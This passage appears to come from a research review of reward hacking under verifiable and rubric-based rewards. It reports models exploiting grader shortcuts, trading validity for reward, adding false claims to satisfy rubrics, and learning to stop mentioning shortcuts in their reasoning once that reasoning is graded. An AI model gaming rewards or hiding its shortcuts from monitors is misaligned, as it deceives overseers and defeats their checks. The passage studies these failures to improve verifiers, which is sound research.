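The train shortcut became more common during training, while the share of wrong programs stayed the same, possibly because the exploits differ in how widely they work. Listing names succeeds on every train puzzle, and a lone brace can succeed on any mathematics problem, so rewarding either trick on one problem makes it more likely on all the others. A wrong program usually passes the tests of only one task, so its reward carries over much less. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models and kinds of problem.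 If it is right, ordinary training should produce general-purpose tricks more readily than new kinds of mathematical error.

### Flaws that earn little or no penalty

A reward can also favor one part of a solution to the detriment of another. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems. One version was rewarded for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. Another was rewarded only for its final answer, and others for a mixture of the two. The first column of figures covers 1,319 problems, and the rest cover 45.

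| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid solutions | Average difference from reference length | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps | 79% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps | 64% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps | 77% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps | 84% |

The model trained on the step reward alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. GPT-4o labeled the errors and found frequent contradictions in this model's solutions, while the model trained on answers made more derivation and arithmetic errors. Training on the step reward, which checked calculations but not contradictions, seems to have shifted errors from derivation and arithmetic toward contradictions.

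Length may explain many of the contradictions, since the solutions with the most contradictions were also the longest, and a longer solution has more room to contradict itself. Adding a 10% weight for the final answer brought the validity score back up to 60%, although checking the final answer does not detect contradictions either. Those solutions were also much closer to the reference length.

The evidence is weak in other ways too. The validity scores of 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions out of 45, and a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The model trained to match the reference steps also matched them less often than the untrained model did. The table contradicts the abstract's description of the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid. The result is a reason to look for the same pattern in larger models, with people labeling the errors.

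Rubrics are the closest thing in practice to an explicit catalog of errors, and they make it easier to examine the errors that fall outside it. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges who were not shown the rubric rate their medical model's answers on seven-point scales. The model trained with the strong verifier scored 1.07 points higher than the original model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

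They suggest that a rubric can easily list the facts an answer should include, but hardly every way an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly false. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the criteria that required including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those that checked truth or required leaving something out, down slightly from 51.6%. Its answers also made more claims, including more false ones.

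Some criteria did cover factual errors, but they belonged to a group with only 8.6% of the total weight, and a model could gain more by adding relevant material than it lost through an occasional falsehood. Listing an error may therefore make little difference if the penalty is small. A study of error catalogs should record how heavily the verifier penalizes each type of error, as well as whether the catalog includes it.

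A stronger verifier reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions with the weak verifier, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The benefit of correcting the verifier's mistakes was therefore not fully offset by added harm from flaws that the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and used language models as judges.

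The strong verifier also stopped the problem from growing. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier newly judged satisfied in each stretch of training. On medical questions, the share of these that a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise against the weak verifier.

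### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

A flaw can also seem to disappear because the model no longer describes it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the effects of training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The passage's figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

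During this run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the suspicious features, the model would take 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is in how often certain words appear, and it greatly overstates any improvement in the model's behavior.

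The pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. This comparison does not establish that the pressure also caused the 26% rise, which might have happened in either run.

This is a change in what the model disclosed, and the figures do not show whether it took different kinds of shortcut. The distinction matters less to a verifier that relies on the written reasoning, because the same shortcut is harder to catch when the model no longer admits it, which is a shift within a type. A verifier that checks only the finished work would be unaffected. Researchers who count shortcuts by reading the reasoning would be misled, because they would see fewer of them while the real number rose.

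### Adding to the rubric during training

If a fixed rubric misses important flaws, developers can add criteria as new flaws appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers from the model in training with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. DR Tulu, a system described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), keeps adding rules against newly observed ways of gaming the reward. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise the criteria and their weights, while keeping the original requirements.

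A rubric can become less useful for training even if the grader applies it perfectly. *RARE* (2026) tracked criteria on which all eight of a model's attempts at a task received full credit, and which therefore no longer distinguished between those attempts. The number of these criteria grew throughout training, more steeply later on. As it grows, differences in reward come from fewer criteria, while flaws outside the rubric still go unpenalized.

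*RARE* also tests the effect of revising the list in a controlled experiment. For each of three types of video script, training split into two branches from the same checkpoint. One branch kept the original rubric, and the other used a rubric revised with evidence from three recent training steps. Both branches received the data in the same order, and both rubrics stayed fixed for the next 20 steps. The revised rubric led to better scripts for all three types.

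These gains suggest that extending a catalog can reduce flaws overall, at least for a while. Researchers would have to judge the answers against the original rubric to find out whether the remaining flaws are of new types.

Revising the rubric in response to the model's answers also catches a flaw only after it appears, when the model may already have been rewarded for it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model cannot keep optimizing against the same list. This may make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot penalize a flaw that none of them covers.

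*Rubric Dropout* measures success partly by counting the criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge rejects. That count would miss any flaw outside the rubric. The paired branches in *RARE* offer a better starting point. People who had not seen either rubric could list the flaws in scripts from both branches. Researchers could then compare the lists with the original rubric and count how many flaws the revision removed and how many new ones replaced them.
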